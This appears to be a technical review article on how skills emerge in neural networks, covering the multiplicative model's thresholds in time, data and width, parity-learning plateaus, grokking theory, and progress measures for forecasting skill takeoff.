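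They first trained networks on a single skill and found that D_c = 800 approximates the results. They then used this value for all five skills. A skill with frequency p makes up about pD of the D examples in a training set, so it should reach full strength when

D = D_c/p = 800/p

The table gives these thresholds for α = 0.6. The last two columns show how far the next skill has progressed at each threshold, according to the published formula and the direct calculation. All figures follow from the formulas and the published settings.

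| Skill | Frequency | Total examples needed | Strength of next skill (published) | Strength of next skill (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1,350 | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 4,100 | 31% | 52% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 7,800 | 39% | 63% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 12,400 | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 17,700 | – | – |

The thresholds grow as k^(α+1), just as the onset times do, so the fifth skill needs about 13 times as much data as the first. Chance has little effect on the thresholds, because a set of 17,700 random examples contains 800 examples of the fifth skill, give or take about 28, an uncertainty of 3% or 4%.

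In the trained networks, the five skills appeared at roughly the predicted dataset sizes. This suggests that a network needs about the same number of examples of each skill, and that examples of other skills have little effect on that number. Michaud and colleagues had assumed such a fixed requirement in the quantization model. The result is plausible for this task because the skills have no relevant bits in common, so an example of one skill contains no information about which bits matter for another. Skills that build on each other would be a harder test of the assumption.

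The need for 800 examples comes more from the network and its training than from the task. Each skill has 4,960 possible sets of three bits, and a random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A program that checked every set would almost always find the right one within 20 examples. The network needs about forty times as many, and the multiplicative model does not explain why. A network of a different width, or one that had to find four relevant bits, might need a different number.

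The fitted value of D_c also depends on which formula is used. With D_c = 800, the published curve reaches half strength at 600 examples of the skill. The corrected formula gives a straight line, which would reach full strength at 1,200 examples if it passed through the same point. Fitting the corrected formula to the middle of the rise would therefore make all five thresholds 50% larger but leave their ratios unchanged.

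### Why networks rise more sharply with data

Nam and colleagues report that the network's strength on each skill rises more abruptly with dataset size than their model predicts. The difference is greatest when a skill has far fewer than D_c examples. In the model, even a few examples give the skill some strength, but the network needs more before it shows any.

The correction makes this mismatch larger. A skill reaches 5% of its target strength after 78 examples under the published formula, but after only 40 under the direct calculation. In the network, the skill starts to rise later than in either version.

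They attribute this to the model separating the skills completely, which the network doesn't do. In the model, an example of a rare skill can affect only that skill's components. In the network, all examples act on the same hidden units, most of which respond to the frequent skills, so a few examples of a rare skill may act as noise, like mislabeled examples of a frequent skill.

Networks can often fit such noise without much damage to their other predictions. Theorists call this benign overfitting if the damage is negligible and tempered overfitting if it is moderate. A network that fits rare examples this way gives the right answers on those examples but has learned nothing that applies to new inputs of the same skill. It needs more examples to find the general rule.

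Nam and colleagues present this as speculation. Part of the effect could have a simpler cause that does not involve other skills. A network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise a small set of parity examples, but this adds little to the skill's strength because it barely helps the network on other inputs. The rule becomes easier for gradient descent to find than a separate answer for each case only when there are enough examples. In the extended model, by contrast, every example adds to the skill's strength, because the components are fixed in advance and add up to the skill function.

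Networks trained on a single skill can help distinguish these explanations. They have no frequent skill that could absorb the examples as noise, so if their skill strength also rises more sharply than the model predicts, at least part of the sharpness must have another cause, and the first candidate would be the model's fixed components.

### Four hidden units per skill

For model size, the basic multiplicative model again makes learning too easy. Each skill needs one skill function with two parameters, so a model with N skill functions can learn N skills. Nam and colleagues give it the functions for the N most frequent skills. With unlimited time and data, it learns those skills completely and no others.

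A network with one hidden layer needs several hidden units for each skill, because a single ReLU unit cannot compute a parity of three bits. Nam and colleagues therefore split each skill function into N_c components, as they did for data, and let each component stand for one hidden unit. The units go to the skills in order of frequency. The first N_c serve the most frequent skill, the next N_c serve the second, and so on until there are none left. If the last skill to receive any units gets only r of the N_c it needs, then

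R/S = r/N_c

All the more frequent skills reach full strength, and all the rarer ones stay at zero.

This formula has the same form as the corrected data formula, and for the same reason. A model with r of the N_c components has correct weights on those and zero weight on the rest, so its output is not proportional to the skill function. Here Nam and colleagues calculate the coefficient directly from the weights rather than converting it from the loss. The conversion would have given a skill with half its units a strength of 0.29 instead of 0.5. Their treatment of hidden units therefore supports the correction to the data formula.

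They again fitted the constant on networks that learned a single skill, and found N_c = 4. With five skills, the model predicts that the first is completely learned at a width of 4 hidden units and that each further skill takes 4 more, up to 20 for the fifth. Frequency determines the order in which skills are learned but not how many units each one takes, since a rare parity is as complicated as a common one. The fifth skill therefore needs a network five times as wide as the first does, but about 13 times as much data or training time.

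A real network doesn't have to use its units in this order. It could, for example, divide them equally among the skills and learn a little of each. But the model's order is favoured because four units reduce the total loss most when they serve the most frequent skill that is still unlearned, and because gradient descent learns frequent skills faster.

### Ten networks with ten hidden units

At a width of 10, the model predicts two complete skills, half of the third, and nothing of the fourth and fifth. Nam and colleagues list the strengths after training for ten networks of this width:

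| Run | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | unclear | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
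| 9 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

(Copies of the table put the second skill in run 1 at 4.5, which is impossible to reconcile with the other values. The true figure is probably close to 0.95, because the caption does not count this run among the exceptions.)

Eight of the ten runs follow the predicted pattern, if run 1 is counted. In these runs, the networks learned the first two skills almost completely, part of the third, and none of the last two. All five skills would have been incomplete if the networks had spread their units evenly.

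The third skill is stronger than predicted in all eight of these runs. It averages 0.71 instead of the predicted 0.50, and it reaches 0.90 or more in two runs. The fixed requirement of four units per skill is therefore only approximate. Three units and a constant are enough to compute one parity of three bits, as in the small network that Nam and colleagues use to explain the slow finish of each rise. The control bits can switch these units off on the inputs of other skills, and one more unit can supply the constant for several skills. A network with ten hidden units could therefore compute three skills exactly, using nine units for the parities and the tenth for the constant. The fitted value of four reflects the solutions that training usually finds, which can use more units than necessary.

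The two exceptions differ in how much of their capacity they used. Run 2 learned most of the fourth skill and none of the third, even though the third is about 1.6 times as frequent. Its five strengths add up to 2.71, which is within the range of the ordinary runs (2.45 to 2.86 where all the values are clear), so the network used its units about as effectively as the others did, but on a rarer skill. Run 7 learned the third skill but almost nothing of the more frequent second, and its strengths add up to only 1.90, so it also left some of its capacity unused.

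Nam and colleagues ran the width experiment 50 times, compared with ten times for data. The strengths varied much more between runs than in the other experiments, which Nam and colleagues attribute partly to exceptions like these two. They suggest that a network may learn a rarer skill first if its starting weights favour that skill. This is plausible with only ten hidden units, because a few units that start near a useful direction for one skill are a large part of the network, whereas a network with 1,000 units has many such units for every skill.

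The optimizer may also affect the result. For this experiment, Nam and colleagues replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, because very narrow networks often get stuck where the loss is nearly flat. They also added weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. They argue that any optimizer is acceptable if it preserves the order in which the network learns the skills, and they expect both methods to reach the same solution with unlimited data.

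The ten runs give some reason to doubt this. Networks of the same width reached clearly different solutions even when all were trained with Adam, so two different optimizers may also lead to different solutions. Liu and colleagues found that Adam also reduces the advantage of frequent skills, so it may have given rarer skills a better chance of taking up hidden units first. Training networks of the same width with both optimizers from the same starting weights would show how much of the variation comes from the change of optimizer.

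### One fitted number per axis

In the abstract of their paper, Nam and colleagues write that the model captures the emergence of skills with time, data and size "using a single fit parameter". This is true of each experiment separately. There are three fitted numbers in all:

| What varies | Fitted number | Threshold of skill k | Fifth threshold relative to the first, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
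| Training time | rate factor 1/22 | proportional to k^(α+1) | 13.1 |
| Training examples | D_c = 800 | 800/p_k | 13.1 |
| Hidden units | N_c = 4 | 4k | 5 |

Each of the three values comes from networks that learned one skill and is then applied unchanged to five skills. This is a reasonable test, because one value fixes five thresholds and their spacing. Predicting all three axes from one value would be a stronger result, but the model has no equation that connects the three values. Knowing that learning is 22 times slower than in the basic model therefore does not help predict that a skill needs 800 examples or four hidden units.

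The extensions also differ in how they treat the skill function. The rate factor slows the growth of R but leaves the function whole, while the other two constants split it into 800 components for data and four for hidden units. These components represent how much of a skill the network can learn with a limited resource. The same trained network can't consist of both sets, and Nam and colleagues don't claim that it does.

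Each extended formula also assumes that the other two resources are plentiful. The data formula assumes unlimited training of a very wide network, and the formula for hidden units assumes unlimited time and data. A network with ten hidden units and 5,000 training examples is short of both hidden units and data. Predicting its skills would require a rule for combining the two limits, which the three separate calibrations do not provide.

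## What follows from the product and what from the built-in skills

The multiplicative model assumes that each skill's strength is a product of two trainable parameters and that the skill functions exist before training begins. To isolate the effect of the product, Nam and colleagues use an appendix to analyze a linear model that keeps the skill functions but replaces each product a_k·b_k with a single parameter w_k. The linear model has the same scaling exponents and the same thresholds in data and model size as the multiplicative one, and differs only in lacking the delayed rise over training time.

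### The same skill functions without the product

In both models, the strength of skill k depends on frequency and time only through p_k·T. The loss on a skill therefore falls at a time proportional to 1/p_k, whether the curve is logistic or exponential. The total loss adds up the losses on individual skills, so it follows the same power of T in both cases, and the shape of the individual curves affects only the constant factor.

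Both models have the same data thresholds because a single example is still enough to fix w_k. If the skill functions are split into D_c components, both models end at the minimum-norm solution and need D_c examples to complete a skill. The model-size thresholds depend only on which functions the model contains, not on whether each function has one parameter or two.

The experiments on data and width therefore test whether each skill takes a fixed number of examples or hidden units, and the order in which networks learn the skills. Neither these experiments nor the spacing of the onset times tests the product.

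The linear and multiplicative models differ in how much their curves overlap. The table gives each skill's strength when the most frequent skill reaches 95%, calculated from the two formulas for α = 0.6. The linear model starts at zero and the multiplicative one at a millionth of the target.

| Skill | Linear model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.002% |
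| 4 | 28% | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.0004% |

In the linear model, a skill can reach 95% before the next one reaches 5% only if the next one is more than 58 times rarer. In the multiplicative model with this initialization, the next one needs to be only 1.54 times rarer. The flat stretch and the sigmoid rise after it are therefore the evidence for a product in trained networks. This evidence is indirect, because a network that has to learn its skill functions can plateau for another reason.

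### Why parity is hard to find

No single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the parity of three bits, so the gradient provides almost no signal at first.

A single hidden unit shows where the signal eventually comes from. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity is the product x₁x₂x₃. The unit's output is v·φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where φ is a smooth nonlinear function and the sum runs over all the bits. For small weights, φ can be expanded as a power series. To find the unit's contribution to the skill strength, multiply its output by x₁x₂x₃ and average over random bits. The constant, linear and quadratic terms all average to zero. The cubic term is the first to survive, and it gives

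R ≈ κ · v · w₁ · w₂ · w₃

where κ is the third derivative of φ at zero. The contribution is a product of four parameters, although the network has only two layers of weights. The gradient for w₁ contains the factor v·w₂·w₃, which is 0.001 if every weight starts at 0.1. In the multiplicative model with the same starting values, the corresponding factor is 0.1. Weights on irrelevant bits receive a still weaker signal, so the relevant weights gradually pull ahead.

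This search is enough to cause a plateau, even without interaction between layers. If v is held constant, the product w₁·w₂·w₃ remains, and when the three factors start out equal, the delay is inversely proportional to their starting size. A parity of more bits has more factors, so the search takes longer. This is consistent with the result that all 40 networks Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained on a 16-bit parity alone failed to learn it.

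Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, propose a general measure of this difficulty called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must find at once. The function x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one input to those already found. They conjecture that, for functions of a few inputs out of d, learning time grows as d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling d would then make a three-bit parity about eight times slower to learn. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under extra technical assumptions about training.

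Nam and colleagues represent the whole search by one number, the rate factor of 1/22. One way to interpret this factor is to consider a single ReLU unit in their network. The unit's output is proportional to the length of its vector of input weights, so its contribution to a skill is the output weight, times this length, times a number that depends only on the vector's direction. If the direction stayed fixed, the contribution would be B·ab, which is the calibrated model. The calibrated model therefore describes a unit whose direction already matches the skill imperfectly and whose weights only have to grow. In a real unit, the direction also changes to match the skill better, and this can happen while the skill strength is still close to zero.

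### A search with a provable length

The networks that Ren and colleagues analyse have to turn in this way. A hidden unit starts with a small random overlap u₀ with the direction it has to find (the cosine of the angle between them), and both layers train together. They proved that the network learns the p-th function at a time proportional to

1 / (η · a_p · u₀^(E−2))

Here a_p is the function's weight in the target. E, the information exponent, is the degree of the lowest-degree term when the function is expanded in a standard set of polynomials. In this setting, E is even and at least 4.

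This is the escape formula for a product of E equal parameters, with the overlap in place of their starting value. The two delays therefore have the same mathematical form but depend on different small quantities. In the multiplicative model, the small quantity is the size of the parameters, so larger starting values shorten the plateau. In Ren and colleagues' formula, it is an angle, and the size of the weights does not appear. A random direction among d inputs typically has an overlap of about 1/√d, so the plateau grows as d^(E/2−1). Doubling the number of inputs doubles the plateau's length when E = 4 and quadruples it when E = 6.

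The theorem also makes the abruptness precise: as the number of inputs increases, the time a unit spends turning and growing becomes negligible relative to the wait. The network needs only slightly more hidden units than functions to learn.

### Do separate time scales make skills independent?

Real networks share parameters between skills, yet a model with separate skills predicts them well. Nam and colleagues argue that the skills have little opportunity to interact because the network learns them mostly one at a time. Frequent skills produce larger gradients, so the parameters useful for them change much faster. Feedback between the layers widens this difference until the network finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next. The network then repeats the same learning process for each skill, with only the scale of time, data or hidden units changing. This would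 explain why a constant fitted on a single skill works for all five.

Nam and colleagues present this argument as speculation and leave a more concrete account to future work. Ren and colleagues' proof supports the argument for one class of targets but does not cover every set of skills with different frequencies.

In the Domino effect found by Liu and colleagues, the timing of the rarer skill depended on the other skill, so skills that emerge at different times aren't necessarily independent.

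Liu and colleagues describe such competition with what they call the Resource model. Let u_i be the fraction of skill i that is still missing. It shrinks according to

du_i/dt = −r · p_i·u_i / (p_1·u_1 + p_2·u_2 + … + N_0)

The constant r sets the overall speed, and N_0 stands for updates that help no skill. Without the denominator, this would be the linear model's equation. The denominator divides a limited amount of progress among the skills in proportion to their gradients. When a frequent skill is nearly complete, its term shrinks and the remaining skills are learned faster.

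A calculation with two skills and N_0 = 0 shows how strong this effect can be. If the second skill is a hundred times rarer than the first, it is only at 3% when the first reaches 95%. It reaches 95% after about twice the first skill's time, instead of a hundred times. Although neither skill's strength is a product of parameters, the second skill has a clear plateau, which lasts until the first stops using the available progress. Liu and colleagues found that this model closely reproduces their simulations with sign gradient descent, after they fitted N_0 to the optimizer settings.

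Overlap between skills has further effects. When Liu and colleagues gave a simulated model more skills than parameters, some skills never appeared, and performance on others fell below random guessing because progress on stronger skills pushed them in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues also observed the Domino effect when one parity task depended on another. A formula that uses only a skill's own frequency cannot describe any of these cases.

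### Plateaus between simpler solutions

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a more general theory of plateaus in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They study layers whose output is a sum over units, where a unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. On their account, a plateau occurs when the network comes close to a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction. Near the saddle, the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute. It then leaves, brings one or a few more units into use, and approaches the next saddle.

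Two parts of this picture are theorems for all such layers, including those in deep networks. Every flat point of a narrow network reappears as a flat point of any wider one. A wide network also has sets of weights on which it behaves like a narrow one, and gradient flow that starts in such a set never leaves it. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Zhang and colleagues support the full path from saddle to saddle with heuristic arguments and simulations, and they analyze its timing only for certain two-layer networks.

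In networks that are linear in each layer's weights, the delay arises as it does in the multiplicative model, because two sets of small weights multiply each other. Each direction grows exponentially at a rate set by its correlation with the answer. Suppose the weights start at size ε and the strongest direction has correlation s₁. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when this direction reaches ordinary size, the other directions have reached only about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₂ is the next correlation. With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if s₂ is half of s₁, but about 0.5 if s₂ is nine tenths of s₁. Directions with similar correlations are therefore learned at overlapping times, as are skills with similar frequencies.

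The stages separate for a different reason if the input weights enter each unit twice, as they do in a simplified form of attention. Units then grow faster than exponentially, so small differences in the random starting weights are enough to separate the stages, even when the data give every direction the same correlation. In the simplest equation of this kind, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 when a unit that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.08.

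The simulations support this distinction. When Zhang and colleagues made all the correlations equal, linear networks kept only their initial plateau, but the attention model still had several. Adding attention heads shortened its plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together. Adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect. So if skills in a language model depend on attention heads of this kind, chance as well as frequency could influence when they emerge.

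Not all networks learn in stages. Two-layer tanh networks with small weights begin like linear networks, but the theory does not imply that they then approach the next saddle, and they probably do not train in these stages in general. The analysis of early growth also assumes that the relevant correlation is positive. For a three-bit parity, this correlation is zero for terms linear or quadratic in the bits, so the analysis cannot be used to calculate how long the search for the parity takes.

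### Thresholds in data without a training delay

Features can also appear abruptly with more data, even without gradual training. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, study a target with two hidden stages. Many intermediate features, each a polynomial of degree q in the inputs, combine into a single number that determines the answer. The strength a_i of the i-th feature falls as i^(−γ).

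Their algorithm does not use gradient descent. It builds a large matrix from the n training examples and takes the directions in which this matrix is strongest as estimates of the hidden features. Feature i contributes a signal of size a_i, while the randomness of the examples contributes noise of size about √(d^q/n), where d is the number of inputs. The feature becomes detectable when its signal exceeds the noise, which requires a number of examples proportional to

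d^q / a_i²

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved that this threshold becomes sharp as the number of inputs grows. Below it, the estimate has almost no overlap with the true feature. Adding up many such thresholds gives a smooth power law for the total error. Finding the intermediate features first also takes far less data. With 140 inputs and q = 2, the threshold for a strong feature is on the order of 20,000 examples, while a standard method that ignores the two stages needs at least on the order of 400 million.

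This cause differs from the one in the multiplicative model, because the algorithm has no training time over which a product could grow. The thresholds also scale differently. In Nam and colleagues' model, each skill needs a fixed number of its own examples, so a skill that is half as frequent needs twice as many examples in total. Here, every example contains every feature and the algorithm must separate the features from noise, so a feature that is half as strong needs four times as many examples.

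A noise threshold might help explain why Nam and colleagues' networks gain so little from the first few examples of a rare skill, even though their extended model predicts steady gains. This is only an analogy, because the networks learned by gradient descent and their skills never shared an input. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) analyses a related target whose feature strengths also follow a power law. It traces the appearance of features one after another, the plateaus in the error and the scaling laws to one mechanism.

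### Why the product does not explain grokking

Nam and colleagues state that their model is irrelevant to grokking, although grokking's late rise in accuracy on new examples resembles the logistic curve. The model's output on a skill is R·g on every input, so it cannot memorise training examples, and its error on them is always the same size as its error on new ones.

The version with D_c components can memorise when it has too few examples of a skill, but this does not produce grokking either. Once it has fitted the examples, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing, so it never learns the general rule. The account of grokking in Nam and colleagues' position paper applies to networks that start in the lazy regime and later leave it.

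*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses a two-layer network in which memorisation has to come first. At the start, the hidden layer computes random features and its gradient is mostly noise. The output layer therefore learns first, fitting the training examples with those random features. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error gives the hidden layer a gradient that contains information about the correct answers.

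For wide networks with a fixed hidden layer, Tian showed that this leftover gradient is approximately proportional to the weight decay when the decay is small. Each hidden unit can then learn separately by increasing a quantity that measures how closely its output relates to the answers. Tian proved which features maximise this quantity for tasks such as modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. With squared activations and an odd divisor, each of these features is a wave of a single frequency. Later, the units begin to interact, and the gradient shifts towards features the network still lacks.

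An experiment on addition modulo 71 supports the role of weight decay in delayed generalisation. A network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 40% of all possible pairs of numbers, generalised after a delay when the weight decay was 0.0002, but not when it was zero. The multiplicative model has a plateau even without weight decay, so the two delays have different causes. The plateau depends on the time that small parameters need to grow, while the network's delay depends on the weak gradient that remains after memorisation.

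## Detecting progress before a skill takes off

During the plateau of the multiplicative model, a skill makes steady progress that its strength R barely reflects. The solution for one skill can be written as

ln(R/(S − R)) = 2ηpST − c

The left side, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line from the first training step and reaches zero at the midpoint. Two early measurements of R are enough to determine the line and thus the midpoint time.

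In the worked example with S = ηp = 1 and both parameters starting at 0.1, R is 0.010 at T = 0 and 0.027 at T = 0.5. The log-odds are −4.60 and −3.58, so they rise by 2.02 per unit of time and should reach zero, the midpoint, at T = 2.27. The true midpoint is 2.30, and the small error comes from rounding. Both measurements are taken while the skill has less than 3% of its target strength.

### How early a test can see a skill

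In the multiplicative model, a single input is enough to measure R, because the output on a skill is exactly R·g. A trained network's output also contains other patterns, so a researcher has to average g(x)·f(x) over many test inputs to cancel them. If these patterns have a standard deviation of about S, the average over n inputs has a standard error of about S/√n. The skill can be distinguished from this noise only when R exceeds about two standard errors, which means R/S must exceed about 2/√n.

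The table shows what this means for a skill that starts at a ten-thousandth of its target strength.

| Test inputs | Smallest visible R/S | Time at which the skill becomes visible, as a share of the midpoint time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 0.63% | 45% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 8% |

The skill reaches its onset, 5% of the target, at 68% of the midpoint time. A test with 1,000 inputs therefore detects the skill only after its onset, while a test with a million detects it about halfway to the onset. Detecting the starting strength would take 400 million inputs. Fewer inputs are needed if the rest of the output is small, as it may be early in training when a network starts from small weights. If the rest of the output has a spread of S/10, a hundredth as many inputs are enough. A pass-or-fail score can make weak progress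 harder to see.

Detecting a skill is easier than forecasting its midpoint. Suppose a researcher with 10,000 test inputs measures R/S when it is 2% and again when it is 5%. The first measurement has an error of one percentage point, so it could easily come out as 1% or 3%. Even if the second measurement is exact, the forecast midpoint could be anywhere from 86% to 125% of the true time. Repeated measurements would narrow this range.

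The forecast also assumes that the skill is a product of two parameters. With L equal parameters, the log-odds rise at rate L·ηpS·R^(1−2/L), which is constant only for L = 2. For three parameters that each start at 0.01, with S = ηp = 1, a straight line through two very early log-odds measurements puts the midpoint at about T = 460. The true midpoint is at T = 99, because the log-odds rise faster as R grows. A forecaster who knew there were three parameters could instead plot R^(−1/3), which falls in an almost straight line during the plateau.

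### Hidden progress on parity

Someone who can read a and b directly doesn't need a large test to detect progress. In an ordinary network, a researcher has to find an internal quantity that serves the same purpose. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calls such quantities progress measures. They are computed from the network's state and help predict when it will succeed.

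"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" reports experiments that trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of k bits out of n. Almost all showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Training does not appear to be a blind search for the right bits, because a blind search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million training runs finished much sooner than usual. Runs that shared the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different random examples. The starting weights therefore largely determine the takeoff time, which makes it predictable in principle.

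In their theory, the early signal comes from a difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with each bit written as +1 or −1, the gradient for bit i depends on the average of the parity times x_i over inputs whose bits have a positive sum. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. For even k, the sign of the sum correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so relevant bits receive a larger gradient from the first step. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, by the same inverse-square rule that limits the test of R.

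Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually while the error stayed flat, and it distinguished a network that was learning a parity from one trained on noise. They based it on the theory, since early weight changes approximate the initial gradient, and it can be computed without knowing the relevant bits. They did not use it to forecast the takeoff time.

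They also solved a special network in which the reason for the plateau is easy to see. Its output is a product of k factors, each a weighted sum of a separate block of bits with one relevant bit per block. All weights start at 1. Under gradient flow, the relevant weights grow according to the early equation for a product of k parameters, while the irrelevant ones never change. With m bits per block, the irrelevant bits dominate each sum until the relevant weight is comparable to √m. For k = 4, the share of training time left after the error first falls to 49% shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. When m is large, the error therefore shows little progress for nearly all of the training time, although the relevant weights are visibly growing.

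### A measure taken from the finished network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a more detailed measure by working out what a trained network computes. Their one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It memorised these pairs early and solved new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The finished network represents each number as an angle at each of five frequencies and adds numbers by combining the angles with trigonometric identities. Removing any one of these frequencies from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing all other frequencies reduced it.

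The researchers then applied two measures to earlier points in training. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method develops. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on that method instead of memory. Excluded loss began to rise at about pass 1,400, and restricted loss started to fall during the same phase. The loss on new pairs did not drop suddenly until about pass 9,400, so the general method was forming for some 8,000 passes without any visible improvement on new pairs.

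Nobody could have computed these measures during that first run, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. Even when a quantity is known to rise before the takeoff, a forecaster still needs to know what value it has to reach.

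### Attention during a loss plateau

Researchers sometimes know the right internal pattern before training because they designed the task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, gave a one-layer transformer 16 numbers and trained it to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Each output should draw only on the one or two inputs it needs. Their progress measure is the share of the network's attention that goes to those inputs.

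This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Two other signs of the plateau can be measured without knowing the solution. In the first 50 steps or so, the network began to repeat itself, until about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal representations of different positions also became almost parallel. Both signs weakened as the attention improved. Gopalani and Hu found the same two signs early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo, so they are not limited to the small task.

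The researchers also tested causation by changing the attention directly. Multiplying attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau last longer. They also copied the attention weights and embeddings from a finished network, froze them, and retrained the rest, which removed the plateau. Copying the feedforward layers or the embeddings alone did not remove it.

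This last result differs from what the multiplicative model predicts. In that model, a and b are interchangeable, and fixing either at its final value would remove the plateau. In the transformer, learning where to attend is a bottleneck of its own. A model with two equal factors could still fit the loss curve, but it would not show which part of the network to monitor.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

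In the multiplicative model, the skills behind a smooth average loss are easy to separate because each has its own parameters. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) attempts a similar separation in networks whose skills are not known beforehand. Its method, POLCA, splits each example's change in loss among directions in which the weights moved. For each direction, it then groups examples whose contributions changed at similar times.

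POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit but not the skill of carrying a 1. Only 51% of the examples in the best of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. 35.5% of POLCA's groups had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

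The comparison somewhat favours POLCA because it forms groups separately for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a good one. But the result is unlikely to be luck, because one of the two leading directions produced a group with 90% carries. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA also found grammatical groups, such as predictions of "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

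POLCA finds skills without a predefined list, but only after training. It takes directions from checkpoints throughout training and discards those along which the loss did not fall by the end. The changes it finds are not visible in the average loss, but they do not necessarily come before the skill affects the loss on individual examples. POLCA is therefore better suited to discovering which skills exist than to warning that one is about to emerge.

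The same is true of a method that follows a model's internal features. Ge, Shu and colleagues compared 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They trained a crosscoder, which breaks all the checkpoints' internal activity into one shared set of features and gives each feature a separate strength at each checkpoint. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually.

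In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order suggests that simple features could help predict later ones that build on them. But the crosscoder needs the later checkpoints to define its features, and with only 32 checkpoints it cannot show precisely when they arose. Internal change alone is also not a reliable sign that a skill is about to improve. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features kept developing from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract features even after accuracy had levelled off.

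### Forecasting by fine-tuning

None of these studies predicted when a skill would take off before it did. Nam and colleagues' calibrated test came closer, because it took its rate factor from a separate network trained on one skill. But it relied on known skill frequencies and used no early measurements from the run it predicted.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, can reveal progress when R is too small to detect. In the multiplicative model, it raises the skill's frequency from p to 1, so the log-odds rise 1/p times as fast. If a skill makes up a thousandth of the training data and is 10,000 steps from its midpoint, fine-tuning at the same learning rate would bring it there in 10 steps. Dividing the fine-tuning time by p therefore gives the remaining training time.

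In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) developed a related empirical forecast of the point at which larger models would beat chance on a task, using only models that could not yet do so. They measured scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly on the tasks. This also let them use checkpoints from a single training run instead of many separate models.

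Fine-tuning moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The researchers modelled performance as flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold E and as rising in a straight line after that. For D fine-tuning examples, they fitted

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants (this α has nothing to do with skill frequencies). They then extrapolated D down to the handful of examples that a model sees in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the threshold without fine-tuning.

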